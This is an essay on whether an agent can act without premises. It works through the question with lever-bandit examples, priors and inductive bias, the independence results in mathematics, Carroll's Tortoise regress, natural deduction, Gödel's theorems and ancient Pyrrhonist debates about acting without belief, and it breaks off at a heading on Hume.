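# Can a capable agent act without premises?

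## What does it mean to act without premises?

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a trading program. A premise is a proposition that an agent represents and reasons from, such as "the bridge will hold". Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether anyone could act without believing anything. The question has come back with artificial intelligence, where designers have some say in what a system starts with. A common answer is that all purposeful action rests on assumptions, so an agent with none would act at random or not at all.

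Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argued in his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that a mind without any assumptions or priors would be a rock. Some philosophers, he wrote, imagine an ideal student of perfect emptiness, whom a good enough argument could convince from no assumptions. He replied that every thought happens in a physical system, and that for any system that agrees with an argument, somebody could in principle build a near-copy that disagrees. Whether an argument convinces a mind therefore depends on how the mind works as well as on the argument. People who reject much of what Yudkowsky concludes about AI can accept this point. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay which holds that competition favours some goals over others in intelligent agents, grants that "Pure reason cannot compel a mind from zero assumptions."

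### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky was writing about persuasion. The corresponding argument about action runs as follows.

1. To choose one action over another, an agent needs a reason.
2. A reason needs a view of what each action will do and a view of what is worth having.
3. Neither view can come from nothing.
4. So an agent with no premises has no reason to choose one action over another.
5. An agent with no such reason acts at random or not at all.

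Suppose a machine has two levers. In each round, exactly one of them pays out a token, and the agent may pull only one. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to the left lever paying, so the right lever gets 1 − q. If the agent values a token at 1 and no token at 0, pulling left has an expected value of q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, and pulling right has an expected value of 1 − q. The agent pulls left when q is above one half.

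The calculation needs both halves of step 2, the agent's interest in tokens and its view of q. If the agent has no interest in tokens, a token and an empty tray are both worth 0, so both levers come out at 0 whatever q is. Even an agent that knew the machine perfectly would then have no reason to prefer either lever. If the agent has the interest but no q, it has nothing to put into the formula. Setting q to one half would already be a view of the machine, that the two levers are equally likely to pay.

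The obvious reply to step 3, that the agent can get q by watching, overlooks that the value it reaches also depends on its starting beliefs. Suppose it watches five rounds and the left lever pays in four of them. Yudkowsky gives an example with the same numbers, in which four red balls and one white ball are drawn from a barrel. One observer applies Laplace's rule of succession (add one to the successes and two to the trials) and gives the next ball a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 of being red. A second observer also follows Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, and arrives at 2/7. Neither makes an arithmetic mistake. Laplace's rule follows if the observer began by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely. One way to reach 2/7, if each ball goes back into the barrel, is to begin certain that two-sevenths of the balls are red, which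 no draw can change. Given the same record at the levers, the first observer would pull left and the second would pull right.

The second observer seems unreasonable, as Yudkowsky says, but the record of draws does not make it so. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that deductive logic alone forces no relationship between the data a learner has seen and the data it has not. Their example is that the sun having risen every day so far does not logically imply that it will rise tomorrow.

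Step 3 does not require a single premise behind all reasoning, such as "the future will resemble the past". *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha's idea that every inference from data needs some assumption, though not the same one each time. An agent might therefore be able to do without any particular premise, but not without all of them at once. This leads to a regress, since each assumption seems to need support from another inference, which has its own assumption. A reader of Yudkowsky's essays also complained in the comments that needing a starting point does not make any given starting point a good one. The complaint is fair, because the argument, even if sound, does not justify any particular premise.

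The half of step 3 about value has its own critics. One contributor to the discussion *orthogonality thesis seems wrong*, for instance, holds that a general AI would not assume that objective values don't exist, which leaves open the possibility of it finding some.

### The terms

Much of the disagreement comes from words that people use interchangeably. These definitions distinguish them, each with an example from the lever game.

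- A premise is a proposition that an agent represents and reasons from. Example: the player thinks "the left lever pays more often" and decides accordingly.
- An assumption is anything not derived from evidence that shapes what an agent concludes or does, whether or not the agent represents it. Example: a player to whom it has never occurred that the machine might be rigged plays as though it were honest.
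- A rule of inference is a permitted step from some statements to another. An agent follows it and need not assert it. Example: the step from "if the lamp is lit, left pays" and "the lamp is lit" to "left pays".
- A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it sees the data in question. Example: fifty-fifty between the levers before the first round.
- An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. Example: after payouts on left, right, left and right, one learner sees alternation and expects left, while another puts the run down to luck.
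- A goal is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, that an agent's choices serve. Example: collecting as many tokens as possible.
- A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history of observations. Example: "pull whichever lever paid last".

Philosophers use the word "assumption" broadly. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that all inquiry and doubt rest on things that people take for granted without further evidence. The University of Southampton's *Justification* quotes his comparison of these things to hinges, on which questions and doubts turn. For example, a player who wonders whether the left lever has stopped giving rewards takes for granted that the lever exists.

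A prior is the most explicit way to have an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues contrast the Bayesian statistician, who states the bias at the start as a prior and updates it with Bayes's rule, with the frequentist, who introduces it along the way by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order. A frequentist choosing between the levers may never state a probability for "the payouts alternate", but testing that hypothesis before countless stranger ones has much the same effect as giving it a higher prior probability.

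The clearest example of how a prior, a goal and a policy fit together is AIXI, a theoretical agent described in *Embedded Agency* (2019). AIXI's prior is a probability distribution over all the environments that a computer program could generate, and its goal is high reward. Its policy follows from the two. It chooses the actions that lead to high expected reward under the prior, so each action is a function of the whole history of earlier actions, observations and rewards. But a person can write down a complete policy, such as "always pull the left one", without specifying a probability or a goal.

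### Three kinds of non-random action

The conclusion in step 5 contrasts acting for a reason with acting at random. This contrast is incomplete because "non-random" can mean at least three things.

Patterned action follows a regularity, whether or not it achieves anything. The rule "always pull the left lever" produces perfectly regular behaviour but requires no view of the world, since a brick hanging from that lever would produce the same behaviour.

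Acting better than chance means succeeding more often than picking uniformly at random would. Suppose the left lever pays in a fraction p of the rounds and the right lever pays in the rest. The brick, which always pulls left, wins in p of the rounds. Someone who tosses a fair coin each round wins, on average, ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. So the brick beats chance exactly when p is above one half, which depends on the machine. If the left lever pays 70 per cent of the time, the brick beats the coin by 20 percentage points. If the wiring is swapped, it loses by 20. A similar limit applies to more sophisticated learners. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the no-free-lunch theorems imply that any learner that beats chance in some environments must underperform in others.

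An action is purposeful if it is selected because of what it is expected to bring about. Pulling left is purposeful only if the player does it for the payout. A rough test is whether the action would change if the expectation did. A player who wants tokens and becomes convinced that the right lever now pays more switches to the right, while the brick stays where it is. Purposeful action can still fail, since a player who wants tokens but wrongly believes that left pays more will lose to the coin-tosser for as long as the belief lasts.

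Random action can be purposeful too. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A player who always picks rock loses every round once the opponent notices, averaging −1. A player who picks each option with probability one third averages ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0, whatever the opponent does. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, cite it as a familiar fact among game theorists that mixing the three options equally has a better worst case than any fixed choice. The same holds at the levers if an opponent studies the player's habits and then decides which lever will yield a token. Tossing a coin secures half the tokens on average, and no other policy can guarantee more.

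The player in these games has premises. She knows the rules, thinks the opponent may predict her, and prefers not to lose. But her behaviour alone does not distinguish her from someone who tosses a coin because she does not care what happens. An observer therefore cannot infer from random action that an agent lacks premises, just as one cannot infer from a pattern that the agent has any.

| Case at the levers | Patterned | Better than chance | Purposeful |
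|---|---|---|---|
| Brick on the left lever, which pays 70% of the time | yes | yes | no |
| Brick on the left lever, which pays 30% of the time | yes | no | no |
| Player who wants tokens and always pulls left, wrongly believing that it pays more | yes | no | yes |
| Coin-tosser who does not care about tokens | no | no | no |
| Coin-tosser who wants tokens and faces an opponent who predicts her | no | no | yes |

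If "action" means patterned action, the argument's conclusion is false, as the brick shows. The conclusion also fails if action means doing better than chance on a single machine, since the brick may happen to hang on the right lever for that machine. The argument is strongest for purposeful action. But the definition of purposeful action already includes an expectation, and acting for the sake of an outcome already involves treating it as worth having. If having an expectation means holding a premise, the conclusion is nearly true by definition.

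### Dispositions

Whether it does mean that depends on how to classify the parts of an agent that do something without stating anything. Yudkowsky took up this point a few days later in another essay, *Created Already In Motion*, starting from Lewis Carroll's dialogue in which a Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the earlier ones are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts that as well and still does not draw it. However many premises Achilles adds, the Tortoise will not reach the conclusion unless something in it makes the step. Yudkowsky calls this a dynamic, which is something that happens inside a cognitive system, as opposed to data that the system stores.

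He then extends the point from reasoning to action. Suppose a mind believes that a toddler is on the train tracks and that pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle", a made-up word for whatever ought to get done. These beliefs produce no movement unless the mind also has a dynamic that sends fuzzle actions to its muscles or motors. Adding the belief that one ought to send fuzzle actions to the motors does not help, for the same reason that Achilles' extra premises did not. One commenter objected that the dynamic would itself need a second dynamic to start it. The reply in the thread was that a dynamic acts without asserting anything, so there is no further statement to accept. This seems right, since a physical mechanism such as a spring can move without accepting any statement.

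If so, premises are never enough for action, and an agent also needs dispositions, meaning standing tendencies to respond in one way rather than another. It is less clear whether dispositions could be enough without premises. Imagine a device wired to play a two-lever machine by pulling whichever lever won the previous round. It stores one bit, the last winner, and contains no statement about how the machine behaves. After the first round, the device wins 90 per cent of the time if the winning lever stays the same in 90 per cent of rounds, and 10 per cent of the time if the winning lever changes in 90 per cent of rounds. In both cases it performs just as a player would who firmly believed that winning levers keep winning, without having that belief itself.

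According to a comment in another discussion, *god vs ai scientifically*, "A mind is built with assumptions that govern its operation," and some of them may be ones that the mind itself could never want to change. The device's wiring would presumably count as an assumption in this sense, which is a reasonable use of a broad word. But the argument in steps is about premises. If wiring counts as a premise, then the way the brick hangs seems to count too, and "nothing acts without premises" means only that anything that acts has some properties. If wiring does not count, the device gets through its rounds without premises, and it does very well on a streaky machine.

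The argument therefore depends on two questions. Are premises supposedly required for patterned action, for action that does better than chance, or for purposeful action? And does a disposition built into an agent count as a premise if the agent never represents it and so never reasons from it?

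## Does mathematics show that all reasoning starts from axioms?

Mathematics looks like good evidence for the argument in steps, because mathematicians write down their starting points. An axiom is a statement that a formal system accepts without proof, and the system's theorems are the statements that follow from its axioms by its rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, Aristotle organised a deductive science around basic truths that people recognise immediately. If even mathematicians need such starting points, an agent choosing between levers would seem to need them too.

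Mathematics shows that some conclusions depend on axioms that nobody can prove from the others, but not that all reasoning starts from axioms. Nothing can be derived from axioms without rules of inference, and some systems of logic have rules but no axioms.

### What axioms settle

Euclid based his geometry on five postulates, which are axioms about lines, circles and angles. The fifth is the parallel postulate. Its best-known modern form, Playfair's axiom, is that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the given line. Mathematicians tried for centuries to prove the parallel postulate from the other four. Carl Friedrich Gauss, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky concluded in the nineteenth century that no such proof was possible but, according to geometry notes from UC Riverside, did not prove this.

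In 1868, Eugenio Beltrami supplied what was missing by building a model of the rival geometry inside Euclid's own. Cut the Knot's *As Good As Might Be* describes a version in which the "plane" is the inside of a circle, without its edge, and a "line" is a chord without its endpoints. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and centre (0, 0), the given line is the horizontal diameter, and P is the point (0, ½). A line through P with slope m has the equation y = ½ + mx, so if m is not 0, it meets the x-axis at x = −1/(2m). For any nonzero m from −½ to ½, that point is on or outside the circle, so it is not in the model. If m = 0, the line never meets the x-axis. Every chord through P with a slope from −½ to ½ is therefore parallel to the diameter in the model, and there are infinitely many such chords.

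With a suitable definition of distance, the first four postulates hold in the disc but the fifth does not, so the fifth cannot follow from them. Its denial does not follow either, since all five postulates hold in the ordinary plane. So the fifth postulate is independent of the first four, and Brilliant's *Hyperbolic Geometry* is right to say that it can be neither proved nor disproved from them. The new geometry is also consistent if Euclid's is. Its lines are chords in Euclid's geometry, so any contradiction in it would be a contradiction in Euclid's geometry as well.

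The choice affects many other theorems. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees if the parallel postulate holds, and to less than 180 if there are several parallels. Even then, according to the UC Riverside notes, the sum is very close to 180 for all triangles in a very small region, so a surveyor measuring one field could hardly tell the two geometries apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry*, philosophers from Descartes to Kant had treated Euclid's geometry as a model of certainty. It turned out to be one of a large family of geometries, and Bernhard Riemann's more flexible system later replaced it for describing physical phenomena.

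A modern case is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, though both collections are infinite. The hypothesis is that no collection has a size strictly between the two. Mathematicians usually work from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets together with the axiom of choice (ZFC), which are more than enough to derive all ordinary mathematics. Kurt Gödel proved in 1937 that the hypothesis is consistent with the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, so those axioms cannot disprove it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. Paul Cohen completed the proof of independence in 1963 by showing that ZFC cannot prove it either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent. With the parallel postulate, one can at least ask which geometry fits physical space. The continuum hypothesis has no such test, and in the judgement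 of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there is no indication at all whether it is true, false or neither.

These results are a precise version of step 3 in the argument. The other postulates do not settle how many parallels there are, so anyone who wants to know needs some further input. But the results concern which statements follow from which, and do not describe how a reasoner gets from the axioms to the theorem.

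### The Tortoise's notebook

That gap is the subject of Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which Yudkowsky's point about dynamics draws on. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in a work of the same title, point out that no logician replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, although a puzzle he had published the year before drew responses at once. Philosophers now regard the dialogue as a classic.

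The dialogue begins with two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's first proof, slightly reworded here:

- A: Things that equal the same thing equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle equal the same thing.
- Z: These two sides equal each other.

The Tortoise distinguishes two readers who do not accept Z. One grants that Z follows from A and B but doubts A or B. The other accepts A and B but does not accept that Z follows. The Tortoise plays the second reader and challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z by logic.

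1. Achilles asks him to accept C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, as soon as Achilles has written C in his notebook.
2. Achilles now claims that A, B and C compel the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise observes that this claim is another conditional, which he might fail to see. He calls it D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He accepts D as well.
3. The Tortoise holds A, B, C and D and still withholds Z. Achilles protests that logic would now take him by the throat. The Tortoise replies that anything logic tells him is worth writing down, and it goes into the notebook as E.

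Months later the two are still there. By the Tortoise's count they have reached step one thousand and one, with several million to come.

The added statements are all true, but they add no information, because Z already followed from A and B. The regress arises because Achilles never questions the demand that the Tortoise accept a statement licensing each step before taking it. Suppose a reasoner has n premises and may conclude Z only after accepting the conditional that leads from those premises to Z. Once it accepts that conditional, it has n + 1 premises and must accept another conditional that leads from all of them to Z. No finite number of premises is enough. Infinitely many would not be enough either, since the Tortoise could accept them all and still not conclude Z. This differs from the older regress about justification, in which each belief needs a further belief to support it,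 because the Tortoise already has all the support he needs for Z and still does not infer it.

So reasoning requires doing something, in addition to any beliefs the reasoner has. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, drew this lesson when he wrote that learning to infer is more than being taught about logical relations between propositions, because "it is learning to do something".

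The Tortoise lacks what Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, in this case the one that adds Y to a stock of beliefs whenever it contains X and "if X then Y". A rock lacks it too, and nobody can give it to a rock by argument. In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky also considers a mind that receives a proof that it would be better off with a dynamic it lacks. The proof changes nothing unless the mind already has another dynamic that rewrites its own workings when it believes this would improve them. The title refers to his conclusion that a mind has to start with some dynamic already running.

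People draw such conclusions only some of the time. One commenter on the essay gave the example of seeing the word "aqueduct", knowing that "aqua" is Latin for water, and failing to connect the two. Another argued that people write logic down as axioms to store and communicate it, and that nobody learns to reason by reading the axioms.

A rule that a reasoner follows without stating it is an assumption but not a premise. Carroll's regress is therefore a good argument against the view that reasoning consists of premises alone, but not against the broader view that every reasoner has assumptions of some kind.

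### A logic with no axioms

In logic, rules can be used without axioms, even though axioms are useless without rules. According to Hazen and Pelletier, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz pointed out in seminars in 1926 that mathematicians do not build their proofs from an axiomatic theory of logic. His student Stanisław Jaśkowski and the German logician Gerhard Gentzen independently developed an alternative, which logicians call natural deduction, and both published in 1934.

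In an axiomatic system, even "if A then A" takes some work. Write → for "if … then", and take two standard axiom patterns, in which any statements may replace the letters:

- K: A → (B → A)
- S: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

The only rule is modus ponens, which leads from X and X → Y to Y. The proof then has five lines.

1. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)), from S, with A → A in place of B and A in place of C.
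2. A → ((A → A) → A), from K, with A → A in place of B.
3. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A), from lines 1 and 2 by modus ponens.
4. A → (A → A), from K, with A in place of B.
5. A → A, from lines 3 and 4 by modus ponens.

Gentzen wanted a system closer to how mathematicians argue. In his *Investigations into Logical Deduction* (1969), the English version of the 1934 work, proofs start from temporary suppositions, and later steps remove the dependence on them. His rule for "if" lets anyone who has reached B by supposing A withdraw the supposition and conclude A → B. This makes the proof of A → A very short.

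1. Suppose A.
2. Then A holds, since that is the supposition.
3. Withdraw the supposition and conclude A → A.

The last line depends on no assumptions. The reasoner only had to suppose A, not believe it. The same method proves less trivial results, such as one of Gentzen's own examples, adapted here to keys and doors. Suppose one key, k, opens every door. Then for any door we choose, k opens it, so some key opens it. Since the choice of door made no difference, every door has a key that opens it. We can now withdraw the supposition and conclude that if one key opens every door, then every door has a key that opens it. The proof uses no axioms, and its conclusion depends on no premises.

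Gentzen's rule for "if" lets one write "if A then B" only after deriving B from A, so it does not function as an axiom. Some versions of natural deduction do contain rules that let one write down certain formulas at any point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) treats these rules as, in effect, axioms.

A better objection concerns classical logic, the kind most mathematicians use. Gentzen's axiom-free system captures intuitionistic logic, whose supporters reject the law of the excluded middle, "A or not A". To get classical logic, he allowed instances of that law as starting formulas, and these are axioms. But he also noted that he could get it by adding a rule leading from "not not A" to A, although this rule did not fit his scheme of one rule to introduce each logical symbol and one to eliminate it. So classical logic does not need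 axioms either. Intuitionists would still disagree with it, but the disagreement would be about whether to follow a rule.

Natural deduction is thus a counterexample to the claim that reasoning always starts from axioms, but it offers little help to an agent that has to act. Let A be "the left lever pays". A → A is true whichever lever pays. Anything else derived from no premises is also true at every possible machine, because the rules preserve truth and no premise ties the result to one situation. Such a theorem has probability 1 whatever probability q the player gives to A, so proving it doesn't change q, and a player who knew every theorem of pure logic would have no better idea of which lever to pull.

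One small exception is that the usual rules let us prove that at least one thing exists. They allow the step from "if a is red, then a is red" to "there is something such that, if it is red, then it is red". Few people would count that as a discovery, because the assumption that something exists is built into the rules, although no axiom states it. Logicians who dislike this use free logic, in which one has to state any claim of existence as an explicit hypothesis.

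### What a system can prove about itself

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, a consistent formal system F that contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic cannot prove Cons(F), the arithmetical statement that expresses F's consistency. To justify its own axioms and rules, so that nobody has to take them on trust, a system would at least have to prove that it never leads to a contradiction. The theorem therefore rules out this kind of self-justification for a large class of systems.

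Gödel first coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about proofs in F became statements of arithmetic. He then constructed a sentence G that F proves is equivalent to the statement "F does not prove G".

1. If F proved G, it would also prove that it proves G, and from this it would prove "not G". So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
2. F contains enough arithmetic to carry out the reasoning in step 1. So F proves "if Cons(F), then G".
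3. If F proved Cons(F) as well, it would prove G by modus ponens, which contradicts step 1.

Martin Löb proved a sharper result in 1955. For any statement A, F proves "if F proves A, then A is true" only when F already proves A itself. These implications therefore never let F prove anything new.

The theorem still allows a system's consistency to be proved from assumptions outside that system. In 1936, Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, using a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Accepting his proof therefore means trusting that principle. The theorem also doesn't apply to every system of interest. Alfred Tarski showed that a standard formal version of Euclid's geometry is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every statement in its language. Nor does the theorem prove that human minds surpass machines,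 although the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that it does. The usual reply is that their argument requires people to be able to see whether any given system is consistent, which is very implausible.

Even if F could prove its own consistency, the proof would give someone who already doubted F no reason to trust it, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Mathematicians also do not need Cons(F) to use F. A proof in Peano arithmetic that 2 + 2 = 4 does not include a line stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If they add Cons(F) as a new axiom, they get a stronger system which, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency either. This resembles the Tortoise's notebook, except that his additions were redundant, while each new consistency axiom strengthens the system.

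### Axioms and learned biases

A learner's inductive biases resemble axioms in one respect. Euclid's first four postulates do not determine the number of parallels, and five rounds at the levers do not determine the sixth, so something else has to settle the matter in both cases.

Axioms, though, are explicit. By definition, a formal system must have a mechanical test for whether a statement is one of its axioms. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, but such a test exists because they all follow a few fixed patterns. A learner's biases need not appear as statements anywhere, and the people who train a neural network do not receive a list of the biases it ends up with.

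Biases also differ from axioms in that a bias can be stronger or weaker, while an axiom is either assumed or not. Suppose an even-handed learner at the levers uses Laplace's rule, which is equivalent to starting as if it had seen each lever pay once. A biased learner starts as if it had seen left pay nine times and right once. After n rounds in which left has paid k times, the even-handed learner gives left a probability of (1 + k)/(2 + n), and the biased learner gives it (9 + k)/(10 + n).

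| Record so far | Even-handed learner | Biased learner |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 rounds, left paid 30 times | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 rounds, left paid 300 times | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to less than one. If the right lever gives a reward every time from the start, the biased learner needs only nine rounds to rate it as the better lever. By contrast, adding an axiom to a formal system can add theorems but never removes any. Two contradictory axioms also make every statement provable, which makes the system useless, while a learner with leanings towards both streaks and alternation still makes a prediction somewhere between what each leaning alone would predict.

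Some biases do behave like axioms. Bayes's rule cannot raise a probability of zero or lower a probability of one, so no draw from Yudkowsky's barrel could move the observer who began certain of the proportion. The two learners at the levers also have a certainty of this kind. Both formulas come from treating each round as an independent draw with a fixed chance for left, and neither learner gives any weight to the possibility that the payouts follow an order. Suppose the even-handed learner plays a machine that pays left, right, left, right without end. After each left payout, it rates left slightly higher, pulls left and loses. After each right payout, its estimate is back at exactly one half, and it has to guess. If it guesses by tossing a coin, it wins a quarter of the rounds on average, while tossing a coin every round would win half. More data will not help, and somebody has to give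 it a different set of hypotheses, much as physicists had to go outside Euclid's system to replace it.

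## Can a person act while believing nothing?

Neither of the learners at the levers could have justified its certainties from the record of payouts. Sceptics in ancient Greece argued that all beliefs have this weakness, and some claimed to live without any. If they did, they are the closest historical example of agents without premises.

### Three dead ends

Much of what we know about these sceptics comes from Sextus Empiricus, a physician and philosopher who probably lived in the second or third century CE. He belonged to the Pyrrhonists, who took their name from Pyrrho of Elis (about 365–275 BCE). Sextus lists five "modes", ways of bringing someone to suspend judgement. Another ancient writer credits them to Agrippa, about whom almost nothing else is known. Two of the modes, disagreement and relativity, give people a reason to ask for support, because a matter on which observers differ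 seems to need it. The other three describe what happens when someone tries to provide it, and philosophers now call them Agrippa's trilemma.

Suppose Anna believes that the loaf on her table is safe to eat, and a sceptic keeps asking her why.

- **Regress.** Anna says that bread from this bakery has never made her ill. She believes that because she remembers it, she trusts her memory because it has usually matched her diary, and she trusts her diary for some further reason. If every answer needs another, she never reaches a point from which to establish anything.
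- **Circle.** Anna trusts her memory because it matches her diary, and she trusts her diary because it matches her memory. Each needs the other's support before it can give any.
- **Bare assertion.** Anna says that her memory is reliable and declines to give a reason. The sceptic can just as well assert that it is unreliable.

A chain of reasons must either go on forever with a new reason at each step, return to a reason already in the chain, or stop at one that has no support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), Aristotle considered a similar threefold division and chose to stop at axioms, as did most of the philosophers Sextus attacked. Aristotle also thought that people who want a proof of everything lack training. This may not help Anna, since the modes arguably apply to anything that makes something else credible. The Stanford Encyclopedia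 of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) gives the example of smoke as a sign of fire.

Scholars disagree about what the trilemma achieves. Jonathan Barnes reads Sextus as saying that all three kinds of argument are bad. But a bad argument for a claim is not usually a reason to suspend judgement about it. The encyclopedia's entry on Sextus points out that nobody who hears that Nostradamus predicted the world will end tomorrow becomes undecided about whether it will. Gisela Striker suggests that Sextus was using his opponents' standards against them, so that anyone who demands a reason for every belief should, by that standard, suspend judgement. On her reading, Anna can avoid suspending judgement by rejecting the standard. In any case, the trilemma is about whether Anna can justify her belief, and she might eat the loaf even if she can't justify it.

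### The inaction objection

The sceptics' opponents thought that a person who really suspended judgement could not eat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* lists this kind of worry about scepticism's effect on life as one of the two most common objections. Aristotle had already compared a person who believes nothing to a plant, arguing that people show they have beliefs by pursuing some things and avoiding others.

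The Stoics, the sceptics' main rivals, had a theory of action that made the objection precise. In Anna's case it goes as follows.

1. She has an impression that the loaf is something to eat now.
2. She assents to the impression, which means that she accepts it as true.
3. Her assent is an impulse to eat.
4. She eats, unless something outside her prevents it.

According to an ancient argument, a sceptic who suspends judgement about everything cannot act. This is an early version of the claim that an agent with no premises would not act. In one story, Pyrrho's friends had to pull him out of the way of an approaching wagon. If the story is true, he survived because his friends believed the wagon was dangerous.

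Arcesilaus, who turned Plato's Academy towards scepticism in the third century BCE, replied that the second step is unnecessary, because a person can act on an impression without accepting it as true. The Stoics answered that this would make sceptics like animals, or like plants that grow without deciding to. According to the encyclopedia's entry on ancient scepticism, Arcesilaus needed a further reply because people often have several competing impressions, and if every one of them set off an impulse, the sceptic would be paralysed. So he added that the sceptic goes by what is reasonable, comparing the options and taking the one that looks more plausible without affirming that it is right. Some scholars think he was only using Stoic ideas to argue against the Stoics, while others think he was recommending this as a way to live.

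Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BCE, worked out in more detail how to choose between impressions. He judged them by how persuasive they are and called for more checking when more was at stake. In ordinary matters, a persuasive impression is enough. In more important ones, it must also fit with the impressions around it. Where happiness is at stake, the sceptic also examines all of these impressions closely. Mary Mills Patrick's *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism* translates Sextus's example of a coiled rope in a dark room. A person who suddenly enters takes it for a snake. After looking carefully at its colour and seeing that it does not move, he takes it for a rope.

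Sextus also retells the myth in which Hercules brings Alcestis back from the dead and shows her to her husband Admetus. She looks entirely convincing, but Admetus knows she died and is inclined not to believe his eyes. The woman really is Alcestis, so checking an impression against others can lead someone to doubt something true. The method also requires having other impressions to check against. Carneades' followers disagreed about whether his "approval" of persuasive impressions was a kind of belief.

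Sextus thought the Academics still leaned too strongly towards what they found probable. His own sceptic follows appearances, which guide her in four ways. Appearances might guide Anna as follows.

- **Nature.** She can perceive and think, so she notices the loaf.
- **Feeling.** Hunger leads her to food.
- **Custom.** She eats bread at midday because people around her do.
- **Skill.** She slices and toasts it as somebody taught her to.

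Sextus compares the sceptic's life to the practice of the Methodist physicians, who let a patient's symptoms guide them to a remedy without theories about hidden causes. He adds that even a dog pierced by a sharp stick tries to pull it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Sextus claims an active life for the sceptic, but not the life of a rational agent who chooses one course of action over another.

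Such a life would be patterned, and it would often do better than chance, because customs and skills carry the results of other people's trial and error. After a few people die from eating a certain mushroom, a village may pass on the habit of avoiding it to children who never learn the reason. Anna can therefore do without many beliefs of her own, but she still needs assumptions in the broad sense, which she has inherited.

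### Did the sceptics have beliefs?

It is harder to tell whether Anna's eating would be purposeful, because scholars disagree about what following an appearance involves. In a much-discussed passage, Sextus writes that sceptics assent to the feelings that appearances force on them, but not to anything unclear that the sciences investigate.

Michael Frede argued in 1979 that this leaves the sceptic with many ordinary beliefs. On his reading, sceptics avoid beliefs that rest on reasons, whatever the beliefs are about. A sceptic can believe that it is day because she sees daylight and simply finds herself believing it, but not because she has worked it out from the position of the sun. In Frede's account, Anna believes that the loaf is safe because it seems safe to her.

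Myles Burnyeat replied in 1980 that the sceptic has no beliefs at all. When she reports that the loaf appears safe, she acknowledges how it looks to her and takes no position on whether it is safe. Barnes compared such reports to saying "ouch", which expresses pain without stating that one is in pain. He also thought that hunger and thirst alone are enough to make a sceptic eat and drink. Gail Fine and Casey Perin take a position in between, that the sceptic has beliefs only about how things appear to her.

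The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Sextus sides with Frede. Its main argument is that Sextus borrowed the language of assent from the Stoics, for whom assenting to the impression that it is day means judging that it is day. However, translators usually render one passage as saying that sceptics grant that things *appear* a certain way, which fits Fine and Perin better. The entry's *Supplement to Sextus Empiricus* replies that the Greek word for "that" can also mean "because", so Sextus may have meant that sceptics grant that honey is sweet because it appears so.

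Others think sorting beliefs into kinds is the wrong approach. Katja Vogt argues that Sextus's most important replies to his critics rest on assent to appearances, not on allowing some kind of belief. In *Neo-Pyrrhonism*, Sá Pereira (2022) distinguishes two senses of acceptance instead of two senses of belief, which he thinks lets the sceptic act intentionally. Striker, by contrast, points out that in a weak sense of "belief", a person has a belief just by behaving in a certain way. Whether Burnyeat's sceptic has beliefs then depends partly on which sense of the word we use.

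The dispute matters less to the argument about premises than it may seem to. Suppose a neighbour shouts that someone has poisoned the bread. If Anna puts the loaf down, how things appear to her is guiding her action, even if she does not affirm that the loaf is poisoned. Her action also passes the rough test for purpose, since it changes when her expectation changes. Carneades' sceptic likewise compares and checks impressions before picking up the rope, so he is reasoning from them, and they count as premises even if he holds them provisionally. If Anna would go on eating, only hunger and habit are guiding her, and living as a sceptic has become dangerous. The sceptics therefore make a good case that action does not require certainty, or reasons that satisfy a critic, but they do not show that a person could act well while representing nothing about the world.

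### Hume on custom

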